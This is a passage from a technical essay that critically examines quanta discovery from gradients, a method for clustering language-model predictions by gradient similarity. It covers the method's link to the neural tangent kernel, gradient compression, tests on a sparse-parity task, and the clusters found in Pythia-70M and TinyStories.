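The input x reflects what the model has computed so far, and δ reflects which changes to the layer's output would improve the prediction. Suppose two samples have the same answer but the model reaches it in different ways, with cosines of 0.95 for δ and 0.3 for x. The product of the cosines is 0.29. Two other samples might have nearly identical inputs but different answers, with cosines of 0.1 for δ and 0.9 for x. Their product is only 0.09, although the computation up to that point was almost the same.

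In the last layer, δ depends directly on the answer. Let u_v be the unembedding table's vector for token v, p_v the probability the model gives to that token, and c the correct token. Leaving aside the final layer norm, which complicates the formula without changing the point, the gradient with respect to the model's final activation vector is

δ = (Σ_v p_v u_v) − u_c

The correct token's vector u_c appears in this formula no matter how the model arrived at its prediction. Dropping the unembedding gradients removes one block of numbers from g, but the unembedding vectors still affect the gradients in the layers below. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, δ also reaches earlier layers directly, mixed with terms that passed through the layers in between. This may be one reason most QDG clusters involve predicting a single token.

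### The link to the neural tangent kernel

Gradient similarity does have a precise meaning, but it concerns learning. Suppose a researcher takes one small training step on sample j, with learning rate η. The parameters change by −ηg_j, so the loss on sample i changes by approximately

−η g_i · g_j

A positive cosine therefore means that a little training on one sample would also reduce the loss on the other.

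The neural tangent kernel describes the same effect in terms of the model's outputs. Let J_i be the table of derivatives of every token score on sample i with respect to every parameter. Let r_i be the prediction error, which is the list of token probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. Then g_i = J_iᵀr_i, and

g_i · g_j = r_iᵀ (J_i J_jᵀ) r_j

The matrix J_i J_jᵀ is the neural tangent kernel for the two samples. QDG's cosines are values of this kernel, weighted by the prediction errors and rescaled. In extremely wide networks, under suitable conditions, the kernel hardly changes during training, so it describes all of training. In a small model like Pythia-70M, it describes only the effect of a small step from the trained parameters.

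A high cosine similarity between two samples' gradients is good evidence that the samples have something in common, but much weaker evidence that they share a mechanism, because having the same answer can be enough to make the similarity high.

One result from training-data attribution suggests that gradients at one set of parameters are a fairly rough guide even to the effects of training. Hu and colleagues used gradients to predict how a small GPT-2 model's outputs would change if it were trained on different subsets of its data, then compared the predictions with retrained models. The best rank correlation was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Compressing the gradients reduced accuracy somewhat, since the correlation rose as they kept more numbers per layer.

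Attribution methods usually also give less weight to directions in which the training loss curves sharply, which QDG does not do. Their standard score is g_iᵀH⁻¹g_j, where H is a matrix that measures the loss's curvature in each direction. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) explain in *LoRIF* that the gradients of different examples tend to concentrate in a few dominant directions. If thousands of samples share such a direction, it is little help in identifying which mechanism a particular sample used, but plain cosines still count it in full. Reweighting the gradients before clustering would be a natural refinement of QDG.

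### Why confident predictions have noisy directions

When the model confidently predicts the correct token, the gradient is small because there is little left to improve. At the cutoff loss of 0.1 nats, the model gives 9.5% of the probability to wrong tokens, compared with 0.1% at a loss of 0.001 nats. The prediction error is about 100 times as large at the cutoff, and so, roughly, is the gradient, but normalisation scales both gradients to length 1.

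Any error that doesn't shrink along with the gradient, such as rounding error, distorts the gradient's direction more when the gradient is small. If a gradient has length 0.1 and a perpendicular rounding error has length 0.001, the rounded gradient still points in almost exactly the right direction. If the gradient has length 0.001 and the error is the same, the cosine between the rounded and true gradients is only 0.71.

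The gradient's direction also depends on which wrong tokens share the leftover probability. Suppose the correct token is "the" in two samples, and the leftover probability goes entirely to "a" in one and entirely to "his" in the other. With the tokens in the order "the", "a", "his", the prediction errors are proportional to (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.5. If the three unembedding vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine of the two δ vectors is also 0.5. This difference lowers the samples' affinity even if the model processed the context and predicted "the" in exactly the same way in both.

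This effect is smaller when many wrong tokens share the leftover probability. If each sample has ten equally likely wrong tokens and the samples have none of these in common, the cosine rises to 0.91. A stricter loss cutoff would not help, because it reduces the leftover probability without changing how the wrong tokens divide it. Using the gradient of the correct token's score instead of the gradient of the loss would remove the wrong tokens from the comparison, but the gradient would still depend heavily on the correct token.

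### Storage and computing time

Michaud and colleagues needed a few hours on one NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory to compute the similarity matrix for 10,000 samples. They call QDG neither very principled nor scalable, which is why they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model.

A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so a gradient with 18.9 million entries takes about 76 MB. The gradients of 10,000 samples take about 760 GB, more than nine times the GPU's memory, so a researcher has to keep them on disk or recompute them in blocks. The dot products require about a quadrillion multiplications and as many additions, which an A100 could in principle finish in a couple of minutes. Most of the time probably went into computing the gradients and moving them.

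| Model | Samples | One gradient | All gradients | Number of affinities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 10,000 | 76 MB | 760 GB | 100 million (0.4 GB) |
| Pythia-70M | 100,000 | 76 MB | 7.6 TB | 10 billion (40 GB) |
| 7 billion parameters | 10,000 | 28 GB | 280 TB | 100 million (0.4 GB) |
| 7 billion parameters | 100,000 | 28 GB | 2.8 PB | 10 billion (40 GB) |

The storage needed for gradients grows with both the size of the model and the number of samples. The number of affinities doesn't depend on the model's size, but it grows with the square of the number of samples. The time needed to compute all the eigenvectors grows with the cube, so ten times as many samples take about 1,000 times as long. Methods that find only the leading eigenvectors are faster, but a researcher with more samples will usually want more clusters, which require more eigenvectors.

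The quantization hypothesis itself implies that 10,000 samples are too few. With α = 0.083 and one quantum per sample, the 400th most common quantum would account for about 0.012% of samples, or roughly one in a set of 10,000. Only the 57 or so most common quanta would have ten samples each. With 100,000 samples, that number would rise to about 475. (The filter for confident predictions changes these frequencies, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

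### Clustering 100,000 samples

Marks and colleagues used 100,000 samples. Spectral clustering was intractable at that size, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers and ran k-means directly on the results.

The compression is a random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix P with 30,000 rows and one column per parameter. Each entry of P is nonzero with probability 32/30,000, and a nonzero entry is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Each number in the gradient is therefore added to or subtracted from about 32 of the 30,000 numbers in the compressed gradient.

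The matrix is sparse because a dense one for Pythia-70M would have 567 billion entries, while the sparse version has about 600 million nonzero ones. *TRAK* (2023), an earlier attribution method based on random projection, uses a dense matrix but generates its entries as needed instead of storing them. Storing a dense matrix that reduces the gradients of a 300-million-parameter model to 1,024 numbers would take more than 1 TB.

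Random signs preserve dot products on average. In the dot product of two projected gradients, the products of matching entries from the original gradients keep their sign, while the products of different entries are as often positive as negative and mostly cancel. Dividing the result by 32 estimates the original dot product.

According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as Hu and colleagues state it, a suitable random projection of n vectors to k dimensions very probably preserves the distance between every pair to within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided k is at least a constant times log(n)/ε². This condition does not depend on the original number of dimensions. After projection to 30,000 dimensions, the cosine between two perpendicular gradients is typically within about 1/√30,000, or 0.006, of zero. The projection reduces the storage for all 100,000 gradients from 7.6 TB to 12 GB.

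Since k-means depends only on distances, it should give much the same clusters on the projections as on the full gradients. Replacing spectral clustering is a bigger change. When a cosine is not too far from zero, the affinity is approximately

Ĉ_ij ≈ 0.5 + C_ij/π

The leading eigenvectors, apart from the constant one, are then approximately the principal components of the normalised gradients, the directions in which they vary most. Spectral clustering with k = 400 keeps about 400 of these directions and discards the rest, including a lot of variation specific to individual samples. Plain k-means on the projections keeps this variation.

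Spectral clustering also rescales the directions. Each eigenvector has the same length, so a direction that 20 samples share counts as much as one that 2,000 share. In plain k-means, the more common direction has much more influence, which puts rare skills at a disadvantage. This undercuts the main benefit of a larger set of samples, which is that it contains more examples of rare skills.

Marks and colleagues don't say whether they normalised the gradients before running k-means, which would greatly affect the clusters. Two gradients that point the same way but have lengths of 1 and 0.01 are 0.99 apart, while two perpendicular gradients of length 0.01 are only 0.014 apart. Without normalisation, k-means would tend to group the most confident predictions together whatever their mechanisms. They also don't compare k-means with spectral clustering on the same gradients, so the size of these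 effects is unknown.

### Newer methods of gradient compression

Training-data attribution also needs a gradient for every example and dot products between those gradients, so its tools apply fairly directly to QDG. These tools have improved quickly since 2023.

Projection was an early bottleneck. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, which uses the gradient's form, δxᵀ, to avoid constructing the full gradient. It projects δ and x separately, then multiplies the two short vectors. One MLP matrix in Pythia-70M has 2,048 × 512 entries, or about a million. A dense projection matrix that reduces its gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers would need 4.3 billion entries, while LoGra's two small matrices need 163,840 in total.

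This saving reduces accuracy for pairs of samples with the same answer, which are the pairs QDG most needs to distinguish. If two samples have the same δ because they have the same answer, only the 64 random directions for x can distinguish them. The typical error in that layer's cosine is then 1/√64, or about 0.13, compared with 0.016 for an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers. Averaging over many layers reduces the error, but it is still largest for these pairs.

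Hu and colleagues made the compression faster by keeping only a random subset of the entries of δ and x, then applying a sparse projection to their product. Surprisingly, keeping random entries alone scored 0.239 in their GPT-2 test, about the same as LoGra's 0.234. The useful information is evidently spread widely over the gradient.

Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also show that speeding up compression further would save little time. On one H200 GPU, their method compressed about 73,000 tokens per second, compared with 27,000 for LoGra. But the whole process of computing, compressing and saving gradients sped up by only about 17%, from roughly 7,400 tokens per second to 8,600. If the steps run one after another, even instantaneous compression would make the whole process less than 40% faster than it is with LoGra. Running the model forwards and backwards takes most of the remaining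 time.

Li and colleagues reduce storage much further by replacing each layer's projected gradient matrix with the product of two short vectors, which takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096 in the example above. With 233,000 stored examples and 1,000 queries, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients, while the factored version took 11 seconds. The approximation should suit QDG well, because the gradient of a single prediction for the last MLP is already exactly such a product.

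*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) introduces EOGP, a method that stores gradients at one bit per number. It finds the directions in which the reweighted training gradients vary most and stores only the sign of each gradient along those directions, plus one scale per layer matrix. On models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, EOGP used less than 16 KB per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take less than 1.6 GB, whatever the size of the model.

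If the directions are random, one-bit storage gives a direct estimate of QDG's affinities. The sign stored in each bit shows which side of a random plane the gradient is on. Two gradients fall on the same side with probability 1 − arccos(C_ij)/π, which is the affinity, so the share of matching bits estimates it. With 16 KB, or about 131,000 bits, the typical error is 0.0014. The match between shared bits and affinity is not exact for EOGP, because it fits its directions to the data and keeps one of the two gradients at full precision, but a simpler version with random directions would work.

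Compression does not avoid the backward passes, and QDG needs one for each token, whereas an attribution method usually treats a whole passage as one example. If each token has a context of 1,024 tokens and takes as long to process as a full passage of that length, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 0.12 seconds at 8,600 tokens per second. Ten thousand samples would take 20 minutes on one H200, and 100,000 would take a little over three hours.

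Better software is also making gradients faster to compute. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a library that processed on average 3.8 times as much data per second as LogIX, an older library, on models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the same compression and batch size. By these figures, computing gradients is no longer a serious obstacle to running QDG on a model 100 times the size of Pythia-70M.

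The quadratic step is also avoidable. Li and colleagues approximate H by computing the leading principal directions of their compressed gradients layer by layer, without building a table of pairwise similarities. They apply their method to as many as 3.8 million examples. A similar calculation on normalised gradients, followed by rescaling and k-means, would approximate spectral clustering at 100,000 samples and recover most of what Marks and colleagues had to give up.

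None of these compression methods has been shown to work for clustering, since their developers tested them on predicting the effects of retraining or reproducing uncompressed attribution scores. A method could do well on those tests and still lose the small differences that separate two mechanisms with the same answer. One could check this with little compute by running QDG on the original 10,000 Pythia-70M samples with full and compressed gradients and comparing the clusters.

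## Experiments where the skills are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the skills a language model learns from ordinary text, so researchers have nothing to check QDG's clusters against. Michaud and colleagues therefore built an artificial task out of 500 separate skills. They used it first to test whether the quantization hypothesis could produce realistic scaling curves, and then to measure how well QDG recovered the skills they had built into the task.

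### Multitask sparse parity

Each input is a string of bits in two parts, the control bits and the task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position gives the subtask's number. The task bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of the task bits, and the correct answer is the parity of that subset, which is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd.

Suppose there are three control bits and eight task bits, and the input is

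010 10110001

The second control bit is on, so this is subtask 2. If its subset is task bits 1, 4 and 7, those bits are 1, 1 and 0. They add up to 2, so the answer is 0. Flipping task bit 7 would change the answer to 1, but flipping task bit 2 would not change it. If the control bits were 100 and the subset for subtask 1 was task bits 2, 3 and 6, the same task bits would give 1.

The network has to work out each subset from examples. Parity makes this close to all-or-nothing, because knowing two of the three relevant bits still gives only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. A network's loss on a subtask can't go below one bit until it learns the subtask, and can then fall close to zero. The task therefore satisfies the assumptions behind the 2023 scaling derivation.

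The main experiments used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and subsets of three bits. The frequency of subtask i was proportional to i^(−1.4), so α was 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of samples and the rarest about 0.006%, or roughly one sample in each training batch of 20,000. The networks were MLPs with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and Michaud and colleagues trained them with the Adam optimizer for 200,000 steps.

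### Abrupt learning and a smooth average

The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The same thing happened when Michaud and colleagues varied the width of the network or the size of the training set (from 10,000 to 5 million samples). Networks learned each subtask only above a rough threshold in width or data, and the thresholds were lower for common subtasks, with some exceptions. The results for width were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting point affects which subtasks it learns.

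The exponents fit the theory less well. With α = 0.4, the loss should fall as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent α_S of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The measured exponent was about 0.45. Ten times as many steps therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the loss, while the theory predicted about half.

Michaud and colleagues attribute this to rare subtasks, which the networks learned faster than expected. In the theory, learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, but the measured time was closer to p_k^(−0.81), so a subtask 100 times as rare took about 42 times as long. This can't be the whole explanation, because putting 0.81 into the derivation gives an exponent of 0.4/(0.81 × 1.4), or only 0.35.

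Another likely cause is that the list of subtasks ends at 500, whereas the theory assumes an infinite list. Going from 50 to 100 learned subtasks removes about 40% of the remaining loss if there are 500 in total, but only 24% if the list is infinite. A finite list should also steepen the curves for parameters and data. But for small values of α, the parameter exponent was below the prediction, so something else must have lowered it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's size may affect both how much it can hold and how well it trains.

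The data exponent was also well above the prediction when α was small. They suspect early stopping was the cause, since they recorded each network when its average test loss was lowest, before it had learned some of the subtasks. When they counted every subtask that the network eventually learned, the number grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts.

Liu and colleagues, who described the Domino effect, also found that the exponent changed when they repeated the experiment with four settings of Adam. With the best-performing settings, α_S was usually between the quanta prediction, α/(α+1), and the Domino prediction, α. For α = 0.4, these predictions are 0.29 and 0.40, so the original measurement of 0.45 is slightly above the higher one. The scaling exponent evidently depends on how the network is trained, so a researcher can't infer the frequencies of skills from it alone.

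### An equation for learning one skill

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* provides a simple equation for the abrupt drops. Let r_k be the strength of skill k, where 0 means absent and 1 means fully learned. The model treats r_k as the product of two parameters, which stand in for the two layers of a network. The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. The result is an S-shaped curve:

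r_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_k(0) − 1) e^(−c p_k t))

Here r_k(0) is the strength at the start of training, and c depends mainly on the learning rate. Rare skills follow the same curve as common ones, stretched in time by a factor of 1/p_k. This reproduces the exponents of the 2023 theory.

The curve is less abrupt than it looks. If a skill starts at a strength of 0.001, it takes 4.7 units of time to reach 10%, where one unit is 1/(c p_k), and another 4.4 to reach 90%. The climb lasts nearly as long as the plateau, so even when skills are discrete by design, describing them as "learned or not learned" is only an approximation.

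To test the model, its developers measured how quickly a real two-layer network learned a single parity subtask, used the result to set one constant, and predicted when a network with five subtasks would learn each of them. The model predicted well when the network would begin to learn each subtask, but the network took longer than predicted to finish. They also estimated that the network needed about 800 samples and four hidden neurons per subtask. In a few runs, a small network used its neurons on a rarer subtask at the expense of a more common one, contrary to the strict order that QH2 assumes.

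### QDG on the parity task

Michaud and colleagues then ran QDG on a network with 500 hidden neurons. They drew 10,000 samples on which its loss was close to zero, computed the gradient of the loss on each with respect to all the network's parameters, and clustered the samples as they had for text. They arranged the affinity matrix by true subtask and found that samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients, on average, than samples from different subtasks.

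I think this comparison is more informative than a similar one on text would be,

 because the answers can't explain the result. Every subtask has the same two answers, equally often, so two samples from one subtask are no more likely to share an answer than two from different subtasks. The inputs explain very little of it either. Two samples from the same subtask share a control bit, and the first layer's gradient depends directly on the input. But each input also has about 50 task bits switched on, and any two inputs have about 25 of those in common by chance. The shared control bit raises the cosine between the inputs only from about 25/51 to 26/51, or from 0.49 to 0.51. Any larger difference in similarity has to come from the way the samples use the hidden neurons.

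The clusters themselves did less well. Their sizes had a slope of about −1.1 on a rank-frequency plot, compared with −1.4 for the true subtask frequencies. A slope of −1.4 makes the hundredth group about 630 times smaller than the first, while a slope of −1.1 makes it only about 160 times smaller. Estimating α from the cluster sizes would give about 0.1 instead of 0.4.

One possible reason is that k-means tends to split very large groups and merge very small ones, which evens out the sizes. Many of the groups were very small, since at these frequencies only about 65 of the 500 subtasks would have ten or more samples in a set of 10,000.

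Michaud and colleagues don't report a score for how well the clusters match the true subtasks, although the control bits give the correct label for every sample. They could have reported, for example, what share of the pairs in the same cluster also came from the same subtask. The slope can't replace such a score, since clusters of the right sizes could still contain the wrong samples. The experiment therefore shows that the gradients contain information about the subtasks, but not how much of it QDG recovers.

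The test is also easy in some respects. No sample needs more than one skill, so the method never has to handle polygenic samples, and no subtask builds on another. The network has one hidden layer and no attention.

### The envelope method

The slope of a rank-frequency curve depends on k, the number of clusters the researcher chooses. It also depends on which part of the curve the researcher measures, because the curves tend to sag and then drop sharply at the end. Michaud and colleagues therefore ran the clustering with many values of k, plotted all the curves on the same logarithmic axes, and measured the slope of the envelope, which is the line along their top edge. In simulations, the envelope kept a steady slope over a fairly wide range of ranks, even though the individual curves did not.

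However, an envelope can have a slope near −1 for reasons unrelated to skills. If an algorithm ignored the data and divided 10,000 samples into k equal clusters, the curve for k = 100 would be a flat line at a size of 100, ending at rank 100. For k = 1,000, it would be a flat line at a size of 10, ending at rank 1,000. The envelope would pass through the ends of these lines, where the size is 10,000 divided by the rank, so its slope would be exactly −1.

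The envelope can have a slope of −1 even when the clusters are unequal. A curve for k clusters always has length k and average height 10,000/k. If the curves for different k have the same shape apart from this stretching, the slope of their envelope is −1 whatever that shape is.

Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.1 on the parity task, which is closer to this default than to the true value of −1.4. The default is also awkwardly close to −1.083, the slope the theory predicts for language models.

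### A toy model made of random vectors

Michaud and colleagues replaced the gradients with random vectors to study their method's bias. Their toy model has 1,000 subtasks, and subtask i has 1,000/i^s samples, rounded down. The exponent s corresponds to α + 1 in the theory. With s = 1, there are about 7,000 samples, and half of the subtasks have only one sample each.

Each subtask has a centre, a random vector with d entries, and each sample is its subtask's centre plus random noise of size σ in every entry. On average, two samples from the same subtask then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + σ²). Samples from different subtasks typically have cosines within about 1/√d of zero. Michaud and colleagues tried d = 30, 100 and 1,000, σ = 0, 0.5 and 2, and k = 100, 200 and 500.

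The curves looked most like the language model's when d = 1,000 and σ = 2. At these settings, pairs from the same subtask have a cosine of about 0.2, while unrelated pairs are mostly within 0.03 of zero. With d = 30 and the same noise, unrelated pairs would scatter by about 0.18 and be very hard to tell apart from related ones.

They then kept d = 1,000 and σ = 2 and varied s from 0.8 to 1.5. A steeper true distribution gave a steeper envelope, so the envelope carries some information about the frequencies. But using its slope as an estimate of s led to errors of around 0.2.

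Michaud and colleagues treat 0.2 as a minimum for the uncertainty in language models, which seems right because the error on the parity task was 0.3. Even this minimum is more than twice the α of 0.083 they measured for Pythia.

The toy model is also probably simpler than real gradients. Its centres are independent, so no two subtasks are partly alike, and its noise is the same size in every direction. The values of d and σ were chosen because the resulting curves resembled those from text. If text doesn't consist of separate groups plus noise, the error could be quite different.

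### Later tests on known skills

There seems to be no published test of QDG on planted skills since 2023. Researchers have tested some related methods this way, usually with far fewer skills.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) splits gradients into parts instead of clustering them. The method learns a list of directions in parameter space and approximates each sample's gradient with a few of them, so one sample can involve several mechanisms. It also uses a different gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to move the model's output towards or away from its output on another, randomly chosen sample. This avoids the very small gradients of confident predictions.

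In Chrisman and colleagues' simplest test, a small network compressed five features into two numbers and then reconstructed them. They had their method look for five directions, and each one matched the part of the network that handled one feature almost perfectly. The directions left 19% of the gradients unexplained, and they attribute this to interference between features. They also report nearly perfect recovery on harder toy models, including some in which different computations share parameters. However, in the first test they gave the method the correct number of mechanisms, which nobody knows for a language model.

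Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers. Clustering samples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit to be predicted, but not carrying. They then measured, throughout training, how much of each sample's change in loss came from the parameters moving along particular directions. Clustering samples by these measurements recovered carrying as well. Because they cluster separately for each direction, a prediction that requires both carrying and a digit-specific skill can belong to two clusters. The disadvantage is that the method needs saved copies of the model from throughout training.

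In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) make small random changes to a model's parameters, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low, and check whether the losses on two samples rise and fall together. For very small changes, the covariance of the two losses is approximately a weighted dot product of their gradients, so the method is closely related to QDG. They tested it on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. On a map of 10,000 inputs, the two operations formed clearly separate groups, with a small third group for the trivial case of zero divided by another number.

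This was also a fairly easy case, because the two operations used different input tokens. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the network well enough to confirm that it uses a separate mechanism for each operation.

Some skills may not correspond to groups of samples. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) examines the leading eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel, which also underlies QDG's similarities. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, these eigenvectors recovered the Fourier features, or waves of particular frequencies, that the networks are known to use. If a network combines several waves on every input, clustering the inputs could not separate them, even though each wave is part of how the network computes its answer.

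The parity experiment lacks an agreement score, but one exists for another form of gradient clustering. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) cites work by Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan in which this method recovered functional groupings with an F1 score of 98.7%, where 100% would be perfect. They used the groups to decide how to allocate computing time when running a model. It is unclear whether the method would be as accurate for hundreds of skills with very unequal frequencies.

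Rosser's own results suggest it might not. He fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples of mixed tasks and split the gradients into 500 directions. He scored each direction by the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the 20 examples that used it most. The highest-scoring directions matched recognisable types of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic. But only 5 of the 500 scored above 0.5, and 457 scored below 0.1. Rosser considers most of those 457 noise or overly broad mixtures.

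## What the clusters contain in small language models

On ordinary text, QDG mostly finds small conventions of writing. In their 2023 paper, Michaud and colleagues found clusters in Pythia-70M for commas after the day of the month, colons after CSS property names and the "://" in web addresses, along with a few broader skills such as continuing a numbered list. Many of these clusters are easy to name, but they judged the clusters only by reading them. Their one quantitative test on natural text, which used the sizes of the clusters, is too imprecise to support or undermine the theory.

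### Which predictions they clustered

The samples were 10,000 tokens from the test set of The Pile, and each had to pass two filters.

The first filter kept only samples with a loss below 0.1 nats. Michaud and colleagues reasoned that if a model can't predict a token correctly, it has no mechanism for doing so, and there is nothing to cluster. They also suspected that samples with very low loss are more often monogenic, meaning that they depend on a single skill. The filter removes every prediction where several words would be plausible, and that ambiguity is most of what makes text hard to predict. It leaves text that a very small model predicts easily, such as punctuation, fixed phrases and the second halves of words.

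The second filter removed cases of copying. It dropped a sample if the token to be predicted and the two tokens before it had already appeared as a sequence earlier in the same document. These samples were removed because they are very common and could have crowded out other skills, and because QDG had trouble putting them in the same cluster in early experiments.

That failure deserves more attention than it gets in the appendix. Induction is one of the few mechanisms in language models that researchers understand fairly well, which makes it a natural test of the method. If similar gradients meant similar mechanisms, induction should have produced one of the clearest clusters. One likely cause is that gradients depend heavily on the answer, and the copied answer differs from sample to sample (a surname in one document, a chemical in another). The paper gives no figures for these early experiments,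 so it is hard to tell how badly the method did.

Michaud and colleagues call the copying filter "not a very comprehensive" one. It misses some copying and also removes samples that don't require it. If a story mentions "her telescope" and later reaches "his", a model might copy "telescope" from the earlier passage, but the filter would not catch this because the preceding words differ. In a court opinion that repeats "of the United States" twenty times, the filter removes every "States" after the first, although a model can predict the word without copying. Common phrases are more likely to have appeared already, so the filter probably removes more samples of common skills than of rare ones.

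### Six clusters from Pythia

With the number of clusters set to 400, the paper prints examples from these six:

| Cluster | The model predicts | An example of the text just before |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | The next number in a sequence | A track list numbered 01 to 06 |
| 100 | A line break in text with short lines | "in the hope that it will be useful," |
| 146 | A comma after the day of the month | "Decided January 3" |
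| 269 | The "s" in the name of a decade | "during the 1990" |
| 278 | A colon after a CSS property | "padding" |
| 292 | The "://" in a web address | "https" |

In a 2023 interview with Michaël Trazzi, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud mentioned two more examples: the "t" in "don't" and the comma after "however".

The number cluster is the most varied of these. One sample continues a list of Venezuelan songs and another a table of contents. In a third, a judge lists a city's arguments as (1), (2) and (3), with whole clauses in between, and the model predicts the 4. A dental study supplies severity codes from 0 to 5, and a piece of source code supplies message codes from 0x0a to 0x0f, where the next "number" is a letter. The samples have different answers and come from very different kinds of text, so neither a shared answer nor a shared subject can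 explain the cluster. (The answers may still be more alike than they look. Number tokens probably have similar unembedding vectors, which would make the gradients similar too.)

The line-break cluster is harder to interpret. Some documents have a maximum line width, and a good model should predict a line break when the current line is nearly full. Michaud said in *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability* that the model has to count the lengths of earlier lines to do this. One of the printed samples, a text in capitals about a graphing calculator, fits that explanation well. Its lines are up to about 30 characters long, and the predicted break comes at the end of one of the longest.

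The other printed sample is the standard notice for the GNU General Public License. Many source files begin with this notice, usually with the same line breaks, so the model could have memorized where they go. Every sample in the cluster has the same answer, so a cluster that mixed counting with memorization would look like this one. A researcher could separate the two by changing the line width of the earlier text and checking whether the predicted break moves.

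In most of the other clusters, a simple rule about the last few tokens is enough to predict the next one. For web addresses, the rule uses only the previous token, since "http" and "https" are nearly always followed by "://". For dates, it uses the previous two, a month and a number. Predicting the colon in CSS takes a little more knowledge, because "width", "display" and "padding" are ordinary English words that take a colon only in a style sheet.

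### How many clusters are coherent

Michaud and colleagues report that many, but not all, of the clusters show a coherent behavior. They also report that most clusters involve predicting a single token, but that the examples in a cluster usually share a reason for that prediction as well as the answer.

The researchers don't give a count for either claim. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud said that some clusters "are junk" and mentioned "maybe" 200 clusters of model behaviors, which sounds like a rough impression. He attributed the junk to the algorithm, which has to put every sample in some cluster whether or not it belongs there. In a short conference talk on Michaud and colleagues' paper that December, he again said that not all the clusters were meaningful. The printed examples help little in estimating the proportion of meaningful clusters,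 because they come from only 1.5% of the clusters and the researchers chose which to show.

The judgement about shared reasons rests on manual inspection by the method's developers, who knew which groups the method had produced. They report no independent ratings, and they didn't compare the clusters with groups formed in simpler ways, such as by predicted token or text similarity.

The published clusters separate commas in dates from commas after "however", so QDG does not sort samples by their answers alone. Sorting by the text just before the answer would also separate them and would take almost no computation. Most of the published clusters could come from a method that doesn't use the model's internals.

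Gradient clusters would be more convincing where they differed from the groups the text alone would suggest. The paper has a few examples of clusters that join samples that look unrelated, as the number cluster seems to do, but none of clusters that separate similar-looking samples because the model handles them differently.

Keeping only confident predictions makes inspection an even weaker test. When a small model gives a token more than 90% probability, the reason is nearly always obvious, even to a reader who knows nothing about the model. The reader then has to decide whether the reasons for 25 predictions are the same, which depends on how broadly the reader describes them. "Comma after the day of the month" and "comma where American date style requires it" each count as one skill, and "punctuation in formulaic text" would cover half the clusters in the table.

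The paper also plots part of the affinity matrix with the samples arranged by cluster. Blocks of high similarity along the diagonal show that some clusters are tight, although Michaud and colleagues note that not all clusters are as distinct as those plotted. But the plot is not independent evidence, because the algorithm formed the clusters from the same similarities.

Separate clusters cannot show that skills are discrete, because spectral clustering returns 400 groups when set to produce 400, even if the gradients vary smoothly. Michaud acknowledged in *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability* that the clustering itself enforces the discreteness.

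### The same method on children's stories

Michaud and colleagues also applied QDG to TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. They again used 10,000 samples and 400 clusters, but loosened the filter to admit any sample with a loss below one bit (a probability above 50% for the correct token). They mention no copying filter for this run.

Many of the clusters reflect stock phrases. In one, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a", a phrase that begins many of the stories. In another, it predicts a comma after an opening such as "All of a sudden" or "A few moments later". In a third, it predicts the quotation mark that opens a character's speech.

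The "Once upon a time" cluster is coherent, but it provides no evidence about mechanisms. If the phrase opens the story, every sample has the same context, "Once upon a", and the same answer, "time", so the model does the same calculation and the gradients are identical. Any sensible clustering method would group them, and the size of the cluster shows only how many of the sampled stories began this way.

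The most interesting cluster consists of nouns that the story has already mentioned. In one sample, a boy sees a door, and some sentences later the model predicts that he moves "the door". In the other printed samples, the answers are a wagon, a letter, and the first tokens of "sunflower" and "swans". These answers have little in common, so this is probably the best published example of a cluster that a shared output can't explain. Choosing the right noun also looks like a more advanced skill than adding a comma to a date, since the model seems to have to track what the story is about.

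The model may not need to, because in four of the five samples it could get the answer by finding the last earlier use of the word just before the answer and copying the word that followed it. For example, one story has "to have his wagon back" and then "He put his", so copying the word after the earlier "his" gives "wagon". The same rule gives the right answer for the letter, the sunflower and the swans. It fails only for the door, because the last earlier "the" in that story is followed by "impressive".

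This is ordinary induction with a one-token match. The filter from the Pythia run would have kept all four samples, since it removes a sample only when two tokens before the answer match. So the cluster may show that QDG can group some copying, despite the trouble in the early Pythia experiments. With only five samples and no analysis of the model's internals, we can't tell whether the model copies the nouns, tracks the objects in the story, or does some of both.

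### Cluster sizes

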